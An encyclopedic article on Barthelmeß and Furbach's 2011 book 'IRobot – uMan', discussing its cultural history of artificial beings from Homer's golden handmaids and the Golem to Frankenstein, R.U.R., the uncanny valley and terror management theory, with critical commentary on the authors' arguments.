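# "IRobot – uMan" by Ulrike Barthelmeß and Ulrich Furbach: a cultural history of robots and artificial intelligence

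## The book, its authors and its reception

*IRobot – uMan* is a short German book about the history of artificial beings and the artificial intelligence (AI) of its day. Ulrike Barthelmeß, a scholar and teacher of languages and literature, wrote it with Ulrich Furbach, a professor of AI in Koblenz, and Springer published it in October 2011. The subtitle, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Kultur: Eine jahrtausendealte Beziehungskiste*, means roughly "Artificial intelligence and culture: a relationship thousands of years old", though *Beziehungskiste* is a colloquial, slightly weary word for a complicated love affair. Barthelmeß and Furbach ask why people so often see robots as a threat, and look for the answer in myth, literature and the history of ideas, from Homer to the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. The title seems to echo Asimov's story collection *I, Robot*.

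Booksellers date the book to 28 October 2011, and Furbach's list of publications at the University of Koblenz also gives 2011, but dblp's *Ulrich Furbach*, a page in an online bibliography of computer science, gives 2012. Publishers often print the coming year on books that appear in autumn, which probably explains the difference. A library catalogue entry for Barthelmeß's *IRobot – uMan* records eight preliminary pages, 126 numbered pages and 35 illustrations, 30 of them in colour. The text ends at about page 118, followed by an index and picture credits. A picture every three or four pages suggests a book for general readers, though at least one bookseller files it under mathematics.

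### The authors

Barthelmeß came to the subject from literature. According to the author notes for a later book she wrote with Furbach, she studied German and Romance languages and literature in Munich and Toulouse, and in Toulouse she also taught German as a foreign language and worked as a translator. Back in Germany, she taught German and French at grammar schools and worked on a research project on cognition at the University of Koblenz-Landau, Furbach's university.

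Furbach trained as an army officer and served as a lieutenant in the tank forces before his career in computer science. He took his doctorate at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich and led the Automated Reasoning Group at the Technical University of Munich from 1987 to 1990. Automated reasoning is the branch of AI that builds programs to derive conclusions from stored statements using formal logic. Judging by the titles listed on dblp, he worked on new proof methods in the 1990s and later on LogAnswer, a system that answers questions by logical deduction. In 2011, the year of the book, Furbach and three colleagues published a paper on having a question-answering program take part in web portals where people answer one another's questions.

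This background matters for the technical part of the book, because Furbach belongs to the tradition in AI that starts from explicit knowledge and logic. The book's chapter on the twentieth century also has sections on industrialised war and robot war. Furbach had already addressed the military side of AI in 1999, as one of five commentators in the journal *Künstliche Intelligenz* on a discussion paper about the subject.

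On his university page, Furbach calls Barthelmeß his partner and describes their joint work as an attempt to combine the humanities with AI. The dblp bibliography lists no joint publication before *IRobot – uMan*, so that work appears to have begun with the book.

### Two questions and a thesis

According to the publisher's summary, *IRobot – uMan* (Furbach and Barthelmess, 2011) asks why people often find robots threatening, and whether artificial systems can have emotions and consciousness. It argues that the history of literature and ideas can help us look at current developments in robotics without prejudice (*unvoreingenommen*). This is because medieval myths, the lifelike robots of the Romantic period and the development of AI all raise the same questions about what a human being is, what makes up human consciousness, and what sets humans apart from other beings.

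The two opening questions differ in kind. History is a sensible place to look for why people fear robots, because that is a question about people. Novels can't settle whether a machine can be conscious, which is a question about machines and the nature of consciousness, but they can show how earlier writers posed the problem and what they thought was at stake. Both questions involve the idea that artificial beings disturb our picture of ourselves, because a machine that seems to feel casts doubt on the belief that only people can.

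The word *unvoreingenommen* also suggests an answer, since anyone who expects history to clear away prejudice about robots already suspects that a good part of the fear is prejudice. Barthelmess and Furbach (2014) express this view in a short English essay that covers much of the same ground as the book. They argue that robots pose "no real menace" and that the fear comes from cultural history and religious tradition, though they treat military robots as a separate and serious matter. *Do we need Asimov's Laws?* refers readers to the book for many more examples from culture and art. Barthelmess and Furbach first presented the essay in September 2013 at INFORMATIK 2013, the annual meeting of the German Informatics Society, in Koblenz. It takes up eight pages of the proceedings, and the version cited here is the one they put online in May 2014.

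### Robots, automata, androids and assistance systems

"Robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* introduced the word to English and many other languages. The essay dates the play to 1924, but Čapek published it in 1920. Roboticists today tend to define the term narrowly. When the Goethe-Institut asked several of them for a definition, Alan Winfield of the University of the West of England and Kurt Gray of the University of North Carolina both answered that a robot is "an embodied AI". Anca Dragan of Berkeley similarly described an artificially intelligent agent with a body, whose actions have effects in the physical world.

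Barthelmess and Furbach use the word "robot" far more widely. In a footnote they extend it to machines that people built, or merely imagined, long before the term existed. On the narrow definition, robots are a product of the twentieth century and the fear of them is older than they are, since the robots in Čapek's play already take over the world and nearly destroy mankind. If the wide definition is used instead, there have been robots since Homer, many of them harmless or even useful, and the fear came late and needs explaining. This makes the book's leading question much more interesting. A reader who rejects the wide definition can still enjoy the history, but will find less in it about robots proper.

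An automaton is a machine that moves by itself, usually by clockwork, and is often shaped like a person or an animal. An android is a robot or automaton built to look like a human. A clockwork figure of a boy that writes letters is both, while a mechanical lion is an automaton but not an android.

An assistance system supports a person in a task. The essay's modern examples are cars that keep to their lane, brake for obstacles and park themselves, and aircraft in which computers do much of the flying. None of these looks like a person, but the essay also applies the term to the golden handmaids who help the smith-god Hephaestus in the *Iliad*. The book makes the same connection in its second chapter heading, "Antiquity and assistance systems".

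### How the book is built

The book has thirteen chapters, most of them in historical order.

| Chapter (headings translated) | Pages | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | 1–4 | 4 |
| 2. Antiquity and assistance systems | 5–14 | 10 |
| 3. Golem: automaton without a soul | 15–18 | 4 |
| 4. Middle Ages, Renaissance, Baroque | 19–26 | 8 |
| 5. Enlightenment: from creature to creator | 27–42 | 16 |
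| 6. Romanticism: the wooden doll | 43–54 | 12 |
| 7. Romanticism: Frankenstein | 55–58 | 4 |
| 8. The dream is over: Realism | 59–66 | 8 |
| 9. The twentieth century | 67–88 | 22 |
| 10. The laws of robotics | 89–96 | 8 |
| 11. Human and machine | 97–102 | 6 |
| 12. Robots | 103–114 | 12 |
| 13. Are you afraid of being unmasked as a machine? | 115–118 | 4 |

The book is mainly a cultural history, which takes up 84 of its 118 pages (chapters 2 to 9). A twelve-page primer on AI explains how robots work. Half of it covers the senses (sight, hearing, smell and taste, touch). The other half, under the heading of rationality, covers knowledge in the form of statements, artificial neural networks, and genetic algorithms, which improve a set of candidate solutions by variation and selection. The section that begins with Surrealism, at the end of chapter 9, is as long as the whole chapter on robot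 technology.

The page count understates the amount of AI in the book, because Barthelmeß and Furbach put some of it into the historical chapters. The chapter on antiquity ends with the question of whether artificial systems understand anything. The chapter on the Enlightenment has a section leading from that period to AI. The six pages on consciousness, which is half of the book's second opening question, are in the chapter on the wooden doll of the Romantics, next to a section on "synthetic psychology". The authors try to use an old story to introduce a current problem, as one would expect if the thesis is meant seriously.

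More surprisingly, no chapter or section heading mentions emotions, although the summary mentions them in its second sentence. Chapter 11, which deals most directly with how people react to robots, is one of the shorter chapters. It has two pages on the uncanny valley, the drop in familiarity that people are said to feel towards a robot that looks almost but not quite human, and four on differences between cultures. Most of the explanation of the fear must therefore come from the historical chapters, on the Golem, Frankenstein, industrialisation and war. The explanation of the word "robot" also comes surprisingly late, in chapter 10, after 88 pages on robots in the wide sense. That chapter then explains Asimov's laws, three ranked rules that forbid his fictional robots to harm people and oblige them to obey and to protect themselves.

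### From fear to memory

In 2019 the couple published a second book with Springer, *Künstliche Intelligenz aus ungewohnten Perspektiven* ("Artificial intelligence from unfamiliar perspectives"). The English edition, *A Different Look at Artificial Intelligence*, followed in 2023. Both subtitles describe the book as a tour with the philosopher Henri Bergson and the novelists Marcel Proust and Vladimir Nabokov.

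The fear of robots is less prominent in *Künstliche Intelligenz aus ungewohnten Perspektiven*. According to Universität Koblenz-Landau's press release of the same title (2019), the book centres on what makes up memory and thinking, and what part emotions play as people find their way through the world. It explains AI techniques, including logical inference, machine learning and neural networks, alongside ideas from philosophy, art, psychology and neurobiology. On his University of Koblenz page, Furbach picks out the example of Proust's madeleine, the small cake whose taste brings back a stretch of the narrator's past. It is a good choice for someone who has spent decades on storing and retrieving knowledge in machines, because the narrator's memory returns without a query.

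Emotion, absent from the 2011 headings, is now discussed in two contexts. The first is whether an AI system could feel anything with the quality of a human feeling. Universität Koblenz-Landau adds that, according to psychology, people readily project their own feelings onto whatever faces them, and so can treat a robot as though it had the emotions it outwardly displays. That would happen whether or not the robot felt anything. The second context is reasoning. Findings in cognitive psychology indicate that people do not draw conclusions by rational mechanisms alone, and that parts of the brain responsible for emotion matter when a decision has to be both quick and good. According to the press release, AI researchers are trying to learn from this.

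Barthelmeß and Furbach also changed the role they give to the humanities. In 2011 they wanted literature and the history of ideas to free the public from prejudice about robots. By 2019 they also wanted these fields to inform the building of machines. They reasoned that engineers model intelligent machines on human beings, because people want to communicate with them, and therefore need to understand how people think and act. This claim is more ambitious and harder to support, since an engineer would have to learn something from Bergson or Proust that can't be learned from psychology. The press release qualifies it with "womöglich" (perhaps). The release also describes the intended readers as people without a primarily technical interest and natural scientists who might take to the humanities. The first book, with its mixture of Homer and neural networks, would suit the same two groups.

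Barthelmeß and Furbach continued to pursue the second of their original questions, publishing on consciousness in the journal *Künstliche Intelligenz* and in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* in 2021.

### Reception

A general search found no signed review of *IRobot – uMan*, though German journals and newspapers may have reviewed it at the time. Barthelmeß and Furbach later wrote the article on robotics for the eighth edition of the *Staatslexikon*, a German reference work on state and society, in 2019. With Uwe Lorenz, they also contributed a chapter on AI and other school subjects to a 2024 handbook for teachers, which Furbach co-edited. These commissions suggest that the two authors were well regarded, but they don't show how the 2011 book was received.

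The essay may have reached more readers, since it is short, free and in English. In December 2014 the robotics site Robohub published *From literature to living rooms*, an article by Diana Marina Cooper, who had a legal role at the drone company PrecisionHawk. The article closely resembles the essay. It traces the dark view of robots to the Golem and *Frankenstein*, moves on to Asimov's laws, and contrasts Western unease with Japan. Both mention that the Japanese foreign ministry made Astro Boy, a robot boy from the comics, its envoy for safe overseas travel in 2007. Cooper also asked Tony Dyson, the designer of R2-D2 in *Star Wars*, whether we will need Asimov's laws, a question that is nearly the essay's title. Dyson would have liked to say yes, but pointed to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had said that he could not build such laws into his robots.

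Cooper names neither Barthelmess nor Furbach, and the Golem, Frankenstein and Astro Boy are widely used examples, so the resemblance suggests but does not prove that Cooper knew the essay. Either way, the conclusion is Cooper's own. Writing on Robohub, Cooper presents the fear as a practical obstacle: people who distrust robots will resist advances such as driverless cars and robot surgeons, and so will never find out whether these make fewer mistakes than humans. As a remedy for North America, Cooper suggests that Hollywood portray friendlier robots.

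## Artificial beings from Homer to Frankenstein

The oldest artificial beings in *IRobot – uMan* are friendly. In the eighteenth book of the *Iliad*, the sea goddess Thetis visits the smith-god Hephaestus to order new armour for her son Achilles. Hephaestus is lame, and golden handmaids help him around his workshop. They look like real young women and have "sense and reason, voice also and strength", as well as the learning of the gods. Barthelmeß and Furbach see them as a very early assistance system.

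The comparison fits in one respect, because the handmaids make up for something Hephaestus can't do and leave him in charge. Carmakers similarly hand one task after another to the car but keep the driver at the centre, and people seem to accept AI more easily on these terms, as Barthelmeß and Furbach write in *A Different Look at Artificial Intelligence* (2023). But Homer imagined much more than an assistance system, since his handmaids have reason and a voice, which a car that keeps its lane lacks. In *Götter und Maschinen*, a study of artificial life in ancient myth, Mayor (2020) warns against projecting modern ideas of mechanics onto antiquity, and the warning applies to this comparison.

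Pygmalion, a sculptor from Cyprus, carves a woman out of ivory, falls in love with her and prays to Aphrodite. The statue comes to life, and the couple have a son and, in some versions, a daughter. Barthelmeß and Furbach count this as a robot story too. Mayor, however, distinguishes beings built with the tools and materials of real craftsmen from lifeless matter that a god or magician brings to life by command. Hephaestus built his handmaids, so they belong to the first group, and Pygmalion's statue belongs to the second.

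The story of Pygmalion belongs in a history of AI because its hero treats an artefact as a person. In George Bernard Shaw's play *Pygmalion*, a professor of phonetics passes a flower girl, Eliza Doolittle, off as a lady by changing the way she talks. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum named his conversation program ELIZA after her in 1966. The program used simple rules to turn people's statements into questions, and Weizenbaum was dismayed at how readily they confided in it.

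### Do artificial systems understand anything?

The book's two pages on this question probably discuss the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, since Barthelmeß and Furbach use it for the same problem in their later book. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with boxes of Chinese characters and a set of rules for turning one string of characters into another. When someone outside passes in a question, the person applies the rules and passes out a string that Chinese readers take for a sensible answer. The person understands neither the question nor the answer. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols by rules can never produce understanding.

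A functionalist, who defines mental states by what they do, would reply that the whole system of room, person and rules understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could learn all the rules by heart and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside the person's head, and the person would still not understand Chinese.

Barthelmeß and Furbach add a variant by the philosopher Ned Block, in which the inhabitants of China do the work. Each has a telephone and a list of numbers to call whenever it rings. No one passes on a message, but the pattern of calls turns a coded question into a coded answer, much as signals spread through a neural network. Block meant this as a problem for functionalism, because it seems absurd that a nation of people phoning one another should have a mind. Barthelmeß and Furbach respond by asking whether anyone expects a single neuron in their brain to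 understand the sentence they are writing. This is a good reply to one part of Searle's argument, since a whole can understand something that none of its parts does, but it doesn't show that a system of rules ever understands anything.

### The Golem and the wish to be like God

The third chapter, "Golem: automaton without a soul", moves from servants made by gods to one made by a man. In the best-known version, the Jews of late sixteenth-century Prague live in a ghetto and suffer antisemitic attacks. Rabbi Löw, following a dream, shapes a golem out of clay and brings it to life by ritual. It protects the community well, but the rabbi has to deactivate it every Sabbath. One Sabbath he forgets, and in most tellings the golem turns into a monster and he has to destroy it.

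Barthelmeß and Furbach explain the plot through religion. In Genesis, the serpent promises Eve that she will be like God if she eats the fruit, and God punishes the attempt. The builders of Babel want a tower that reaches the sky, and God confuses their language because otherwise they could do anything they planned. Barthelmeß and Furbach infer that anyone who tries to be godlike by creating life must expect punishment, and they extend the rule from Christianity to all the Abrahamic religions. They find a parallel in Greek hubris, the arrogance towards the gods for which Prometheus and Niobe suffer.

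None of these examples involves a punishment for creating life. Eve wants knowledge, the people of Babel want a tower, and Niobe boasts about her children. Prometheus makes human beings in some myths, but Zeus punishes him for stealing fire. Barthelmeß and Furbach could answer that the offence is wanting to be like God, and that making a golem is one form of it. In the later book, however, they suggest that Christians can tolerate transhumanism, the project of improving people by technology, because it develops existing humans and creates nothing new. It's hard to see why that should excuse transhumanists if the offence is wanting to be like God. It would make sense if the offence were creating life, but then Eden and Babel are poor examples.

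A story in the Talmud raises a further difficulty. The Babylonian rabbi Rava creates a man and sends him to a colleague, Rabbi Zeira. The man can't answer when Zeira speaks to him, so Zeira tells him to return to dust. Nobody punishes Rava, and the same passage says that the righteous could create a world if they wished. Rava's creature is mute, a defect that suits the chapter's phrase "without a soul". But Barthelmeß and Furbach also report the computing pioneer Alan Turing's view that an omnipotent God could give a soul to an elephant, and just as easily to a machine.

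No known text from before the 1830s connects Rabbi Löw of Prague, who died in 1609, with a golem, and the story of the golem as guardian of the ghetto owes much of its present form to a book that the Polish rabbi Yudl Rosenberg published in 1909. Stories of dangerous golems are older. In 1674 a Christian scholar reported that Rabbi Elijah of Chełm had made one that kept growing, and that when the rabbi undid it, the clay fell and crushed him. The pattern therefore predates factories, which favours the religious explanation. But the Prague version, which the essay relies on, took shape in the industrial age, after Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), so it can't show that religion alone produced the fear. Its late date also complicates the essay's proposal to rename Asimov's "Frankenstein pattern" after the Golem.

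### Leonardo, Llull and Leibniz

The book's coverage of the Middle Ages to the Baroque begins with Leonardo da Vinci, whom most people name when asked about early robots. He designed a programmable, self-propelled vehicle, several military machines, an android, and a lion that walked and roared. All of these imitate or replace bodies. The philosopher Ramon Llull of Majorca, who comes after Leonardo in the book but died more than a century before Leonardo was born, tried instead to mechanise argument.

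Llull assigned letters to nine attributes of God, including goodness, greatness and eternity, and wrote the letters around the rims of discs that turn on a common centre. If two discs carry only these three terms, turning the inner disc by one place puts goodness next to greatness, greatness next to eternity, and eternity next to goodness. The user can read the first pair as "goodness is great" or "greatness is good". Three terms therefore give three pairs and six statements, and all nine give 36 pairs and 72 statements. A third disc adds 84 combinations of three different terms.

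Llull hoped to convert Muslims and Jews in this way, starting from attributes of God that they already accepted. The discs let the user go through every combination, but they don't determine which ones are true. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who knew Llull's work, also wanted a method for determining that. He built calculating machines and believed that human reasoning could be reduced to calculation with symbols. With such a method, philosophers who disagreed would stop debating and say *calculemus*, "let us calculate".

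Furbach's own field, automated reasoning, descends from this idea. Barthelmeß and Furbach (2021), in *Künstliche Intelligenz, quo vadis?*, illustrate it with the standard example. Given that all humans are mortal and that Socrates is human, a program derives that Socrates is mortal and can explain why. The method has also settled a dispute in mathematics. In 1998 Thomas Hales presented a proof of Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. After four years, twelve reviewers were only "99 percent sure" of it, as Barthelmeß and Furbach recount. Hales and his colleagues then formalised the whole proof, verified it with proof software, and published the result in 2017.

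Everyday knowledge is harder to calculate with. In one test in the 2021 article, a program is given the sentence "My body casts a shadow on the grass" and must decide whether the cause was the sun rising or someone mowing the grass. It needs the facts that shadows come from light, that the sun gives light, and that the length of the grass hardly matters. Deriving the answer from these facts is easy, but finding them among everything else the program has stored is hard. Google's collection already held 500 billion facts in May 2020. Barthelmeß and Furbach concede that statistical methods did much better on such questions, though these methods could not explain their answers directly. This is quite an admission for someone from the logical tradition, because the systems that came closest to everyday reasoning didn't work as Leibniz had imagined.

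### Clockwork and the chess Turk

René Descartes described the human body as a kind of automaton with a separate soul. Barthelmeß and Furbach see the same division in early AI, which concentrated on the "mind" and treated the body as an accessory. Their example is Shakey, an early mobile robot from Stanford. Shakey was a man-sized tower of electronics on wheels, connected by a cable to a computer in the next room. It paused for a long time between movements while the computer calculated the next one.

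Eighteenth-century craftsmen started from the body and built androids that wrote letters, drew pictures or played music. Owners could program some of them. The most famous is probably the writing boy that the Swiss watchmaker Pierre Jaquet-Droz and his colleagues completed in the 1770s. Forty adjustable pieces on a wheel determine the text, one for each character. Each piece selects a set of cams (discs with irregular edges), which turn to guide the boy's hand sideways and up and down and press the pen to the paper. Adjusting the pieces changes the text. Like the person in Searle's room, the boy does not understand what he writes.

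Wolfgang von Kempelen presented a more impressive machine in 1770, a figure in Turkish dress that played chess and usually won. It toured Europe and North America for decades, and its admirers included Maria Theresa, Napoleon and Benjamin Franklin. A human player hidden in the cabinet followed the game using magnets under the board and moved the figure's arm with levers. Barthelmeß and Furbach note that nobody exposed the fraud for more than fifty years, until the 1820s. They conjecture that people wanted to believe in the machine because the Enlightenment had put such trust in reason and scientific method.

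This may be true of some spectators, but others were suspicious from early on. The English writer Philip Thicknesse argued in 1784 that someone was hiding in the cabinet, and in 1789 a Saxon nobleman, Joseph Friedrich zu Racknitz, published a reconstruction with a concealed player. Working out exactly how the trick was done took much longer. Kempelen was also a good showman, who opened the doors before each game to display the clockwork, so people had a better reason to believe than simply wanting to.

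### Olimpia and the wooden doll

Romantic fiction treated the same clockwork differently. Barthelmeß and Furbach describe Romanticism as a reaction against the "pure reason" of the Enlightenment and against the beginnings of industry, and as a turn towards feeling, the mysterious and the unconscious. For writers with these interests, a machine in human shape raised the question of what feeling looks like from outside, and was no longer mainly a triumph of skill.

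In E. T. A. Hoffmann's story "The Sandman" (1816), the student Nathanael falls in love with Olimpia, his professor's daughter. She says almost nothing except "Ach, ach!", yet he is convinced that no one has ever understood him so well. She is an automaton that the professor and an accomplice have built. When Nathanael sees them tear her apart in a quarrel, he loses his mind, and he later throws himself from a tower. Barthelmeß and Furbach compare his delusion with that of the Turk's admirers, and also mention Jacques Offenbach's opera, in which the doll has to be wound up several times during her song. The comparison is apt, but the aftermath in Hoffmann's story is darker than the essay suggests. Once the affair becomes known, men in the town ask their sweethearts to sing and dance a little out of time, to make sure they aren't in love with a doll.

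The book's section heading "synthetic psychology" almost certainly comes from *Vehicles: Experiments in Synthetic Psychology* (1984), in which the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined toy vehicles with wiring simple enough for anyone to follow. One has a light sensor and a motor on each side, and each motor runs faster when the sensor connected to it receives more light. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, a lamp to the left speeds up the left wheel, and the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp. An observer would say it is afraid of light. If the wires cross, the same lamp speeds up the right wheel, and the vehicle turns towards the light and charges at it, as if in anger.

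Braitenberg argues that behaviour that looks emotional is easy to build, and that it is hard to guess from the behaviour how little lies behind it. Nathanael makes the mistake of assuming that more lies behind it. If the section does deal with Braitenberg's vehicles, it is also the most likely place for the book to discuss emotion. The vehicles don't help answer whether a machine could have feelings, as opposed to showing them.

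### Consciousness by degrees

The book then discusses consciousness. Turing had already considered the objection that a machine can think only if it is conscious. According to Barthelmeß and Furbach, he replied that the only way to be certain would be to be the machine. The same is true of other people, yet we don't usually doubt that they are conscious.

Barthelmeß and Furbach took a bolder position in 2021. AI systems lack the phenomenal consciousness of living things because they are not biological, so there is nothing it feels like to be them, but Barthelmeß and Furbach would grant them some degree of awareness. The two draw on Patrick Spät's "gradual panpsychism", the view that a rudimentary form of mind exists in cells, bacteria and even electrons, and that its simplest form is the ability to process information.

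Barthelmeß and Furbach support this with two scientific theories. Giulio Tononi's information integration theory measures how far a connected system, biological or not, combines information into a single state that cannot be reduced to the states of its parts. The higher the measure, the more conscious the system. Bernard Baars's global workspace theory compares the mind to a theatre. Actors compete for a place in the spotlight of attention, technicians and writers work unseen backstage, and the audience stands for a person's store of knowledge, skills and experience. Baars thought that consciousness allows people to manage so much knowledge. Barthelmeß and Furbach then return to the shadow on the grass. Researchers are trying to use workspace mechanisms to help AI systems find relevant facts, and Barthelmeß and Furbach consider a system that works this way conscious in the sense described.

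The two theories don't combine as easily as this suggests. Tononi's theory concerns felt experience, which Barthelmeß and Furbach have just said machines lack. He has also argued that an ordinary digital computer integrates hardly any information, whatever program it runs, so a program with a global workspace could count as conscious on Baars's theory but not on Tononi's. Even if consciousness comes in degrees, some systems may have none. Barthelmeß and Furbach make a reasonable case that AI could borrow a useful mechanism from the conscious mind, but calling the result "conscious" adds little to that case.

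### Frankenstein's creature

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* has a short chapter to itself. Barthelmeß and Furbach insist that the creature in the novel is not evil to begin with. It becomes a murderer because no one accepts it as a social and emotional being, and because its maker, Victor Frankenstein, refuses to build it a partner. Many film versions instead attribute its violence to some fault in its making.

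This is mostly right, but the refusal can't explain everything, since the creature kills Victor's little brother before it asks for a partner. The making also matters, because Victor is responsible for the creature's looks. He made it eight feet tall and chose its features himself. He runs away on the night it wakes because he finds it hideous, and other people reject it for the same reason. It teaches itself to speak and read by secretly watching a family, who drive it away as soon as they see it.

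On this reading, Victor's offence is abandoning what he has made, whereas in the Golem pattern creating life is already the crime. Shelley's moral would leave room for people to make artificial beings and treat them well. But the novel also contains the fear in a modern form. Victor destroys the half-finished partner partly because he imagines the pair having children, a "race of devils" that might endanger mankind. Falk (2020), in *Artificial Stupidity*, traces to Shelley's novel what he calls Frankenstein Syndrome, the fear that AI will become superhuman and escape human control. He thinks superintelligence is possible, but worries that it distracts people from machines with poor judgement, which can also evade control, for instance by appealing to stereotypes. Falk would like readers to fear these machines instead, while Barthelmess and Furbach would like readers to be less afraid.

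### Were people really unafraid before?

The essay places Frankenstein and the Golem on the "dark side" of the history. Barthelmeß and Furbach say that nothing in the other examples, from Homer to the chess Turk, suggests the inventors or constructors had "any fear of danger". This claim covers only the makers, not spectators. Karl Gottlieb von Windisch, a friend of Kempelen's, wrote of an old lady who retreated to a window seat because she believed an evil spirit was in the Turk.

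Hephaestus also made a much more frightening machine than the golden handmaids. Talos was a bronze giant that Zeus ordered for his son Minos, king of Crete. As Mayor retells the myth, Talos walks around the island three times a day and throws rocks at foreign ships. He can heat his body until it glows and roast enemies in his embrace. In the *Argonautica*, an epic of the third century BC, the Argonauts tremble at the sight of him. Then the sorceress Medea bewitches him, and he grazes his ankle on a rock and loses the fluid that keeps him alive. In another version, she promises him immortality if he lets her remove the pin that seals his single vein.

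The Argonauts' terror shows that fear of artificial beings is much older than industry and doesn't depend on the Bible. It differs somewhat from the modern fear because Talos never turns on his owner. He does what Hephaestus built him to do, and for Minos he is a blessing. The Etruscans engraved him on bronze mirrors as a hero who crushes intruders, when Rome was threatening their territory. Greek vase painters even showed him some sympathy. On one vase from the end of the fifth century BC, he collapses with a human face into the arms of two Argonauts, and one scholar thought he could see a tear.

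Pandora is a harder case for the essay. Mayor counts her among the artificial beings Hephaestus built and describes her as evil. In Hesiod's *Works and Days*, Zeus has her made to punish mankind after Prometheus steals fire, and she releases suffering into the world from a jar. Her makers aren't afraid of her, so the narrow claim still holds. But Prometheus has warned his brother Epimetheus not to accept any gift from Zeus, and Epimetheus takes her anyway.

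## Why robots came to be feared

In the eighth chapter of *IRobot – uMan*, "The dream is over: Realism", Barthelmeß and Furbach describe industrialisation as the second source of the fear of robots, alongside the religious rule against acting like God. In the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, many Europeans left the countryside for growing cities, where the working class lived and worked in far worse conditions than before. Machines dominated the working day, and many people saw them as a threat. In England, groups such as the Luddites smashed textile machines and fought the army. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime, and show trials led to executions.

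Most Luddites, however, feared losing their wages and their trade, not being harmed by the machines. The historian Eric Hobsbawm described machine-breaking as "collective bargaining by riot", a way of putting pressure on employers. The chapter moves on to the writers before the revolution of 1848 and then to Naturalism. The most famous works on industry from these periods are Heinrich Heine's poem "The Silesian Weavers" (1844) and Gerhart Hauptmann's play *The Weavers* (1892), both about a revolt in 1844. German literature of the time supports Hobsbawm's reading, as when Heine's weavers curse God, the king and the fatherland but not the loom.

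Charlie Chaplin's film *Modern Times* (1936), another of the essay's examples, comes closer to expressing a fear of machines themselves. Chaplin plays a worker who tightens bolts on an assembly line until he can't stop, and ends up among the machine's cogs. People in the film serve a machine that should help them, but it still has no will of its own.

### War and the first robots

War may explain more of the fear of robots than Barthelmeß and Furbach allow. Their account of it leaves out both world wars, although the book covers industrialised war and robot war. Artillery and machine guns killed millions in the First World War, so the fear of those machines was not a prejudice.

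Čapek wrote *R.U.R.* soon afterwards, and it opened in January 1921. In the play, a factory sells artificial workers made of a living substance instead of metal, and governments use them as soldiers. The robots eventually revolt and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands, as they do. MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008) point out in *Does Japan really have robot mania?* that countless novels and films have repeated the plot, which they connect with unease about industrialisation and the upheaval it caused.

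Čapek's robots are made in a factory and also work there. An audience can therefore fear that they will take people's jobs, as weavers feared the power loom would, or that they will revolt, as mill owners feared the weavers would. The second fear better fits the word *robota*, which means forced labour. It is a fear that the robots will take revenge for being treated badly, and it can be explained without a ban on playing God or a dislike of machines.

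The ninth chapter ends with a section on Surrealism. The Surrealists often used dolls and shop-window mannequins in their art and were keen readers of Sigmund Freud. Freud's 1919 essay on the uncanny discusses Hoffmann's "Sandman" at length. The psychiatrist Ernst Jentsch had traced the uncanny feeling to doubt about whether a figure like the doll Olimpia is alive. Freud disagreed and thought things feel uncanny when they are familiar but repressed.

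### The uncanny valley

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori drew a graph of how people respond to robots, plotting the familiarity or affinity they feel against how closely a robot resembles a human being. The curve first climbs, because people warm to a machine as it becomes more like them. It drops steeply shortly before full likeness and recovers only when the robot is almost indistinguishable from a person. Movement makes the drop deeper. Barthelmeß and Furbach add that reviewers have described a similar revulsion at animated film characters that look too realistic, and that film-makers now have methods for avoiding it.

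Mori's graph was a conjecture, but experiments have since found a similar dip. In the 2025 study *Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks*, participants rated how likeable, friendly and relaxed robots, androids and real people seemed in pictures. All three ratings dipped for the androids. A 2026 paper, *Examining the influence of the domestic social robot anthropomorphism*, treats the effect as confirmed but notes that the edge of the valley is unclear and shifts with conditions. Mismatched features, such as real human eyes in an artificial face, may be enough to cause the effect.

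Eeriness may also matter less when people use a machine than when they rate it in a laboratory. *Human-like, Animal-like, or Object-like?*, a 2026 study of virtual doctors, found only weak and non-significant links between how eerie users thought a humanlike doctor was and how they rated the experience. But users gave this doctor a low score for human likeness, so it may not have been humanlike enough to fall into the uncanny valley.

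Even if the uncanny valley were well confirmed, it would explain only part of the fear, because it concerns androids. A robot arm in a car factory does not look human and lies at the harmless end of Mori's curve. The machines that the Luddites fought did not look human either.

### Death and categories

Barthelmess and Furbach offer two explanations of the valley, both from the work of the android researcher Karl MacDorman. One uses terror management theory, from social psychology. According to this theory, people control the terror of knowing they will die by holding on to a shared view of the world that gives their lives meaning. A reminder of death should therefore make them fonder of those who share this view and more hostile to those who don't.

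Greenberg, Solomon and colleagues (1990) tested this prediction in three experiments, reported in *Evidence for Terror Management Theory II*. In the first, half of 46 Christian psychology students wrote about what would happen to them as they died and how the thought made them feel. All 46 then rated two invented fellow students, one Christian and one Jewish, on a scale from 6 to 42. Those who had not written about death rated the two about equally, giving the Christian student 27.7 and the Jewish student 28.9. Those who had written about death gave the Christian student 30.3 and the Jewish student 26.5.

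The second experiment tested differences of opinion instead of religion. Students read a questionnaire supposedly filled in by a partner, who agreed with them on either three quarters or one quarter of the items. Thinking about death made them harsher towards a partner who mostly disagreed, but only if they had scored high on a test of authoritarianism. In the third experiment, 151 American students read an interview about the United States. On a scale from 3 to 27, the reminder of death lowered their liking for an interviewee hostile to the country from 13.6 to 9.4, and raised their liking for one friendly to it from 14.4 to 17.8. It made no difference whether they believed he was a Harvard professor or the president of the American Communist Party.

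None of these experiments involved a robot. To explain the uncanny valley with them, Barthelmess and Furbach have to assume that an android reminds people of death and is also the outsider they then reject. In the experiments by Greenberg and colleagues, the outsider was not what reminded people of death. The first assumption is plausible, since a stiff figure without signs of life resembles a corpse, and the 2026 paper *Understanding the influence of AI labels on consumer psychology* still lists it among the possible causes. But the second experiment suggests that only some people would react this way, while Mori's curve is meant to hold for people in general.

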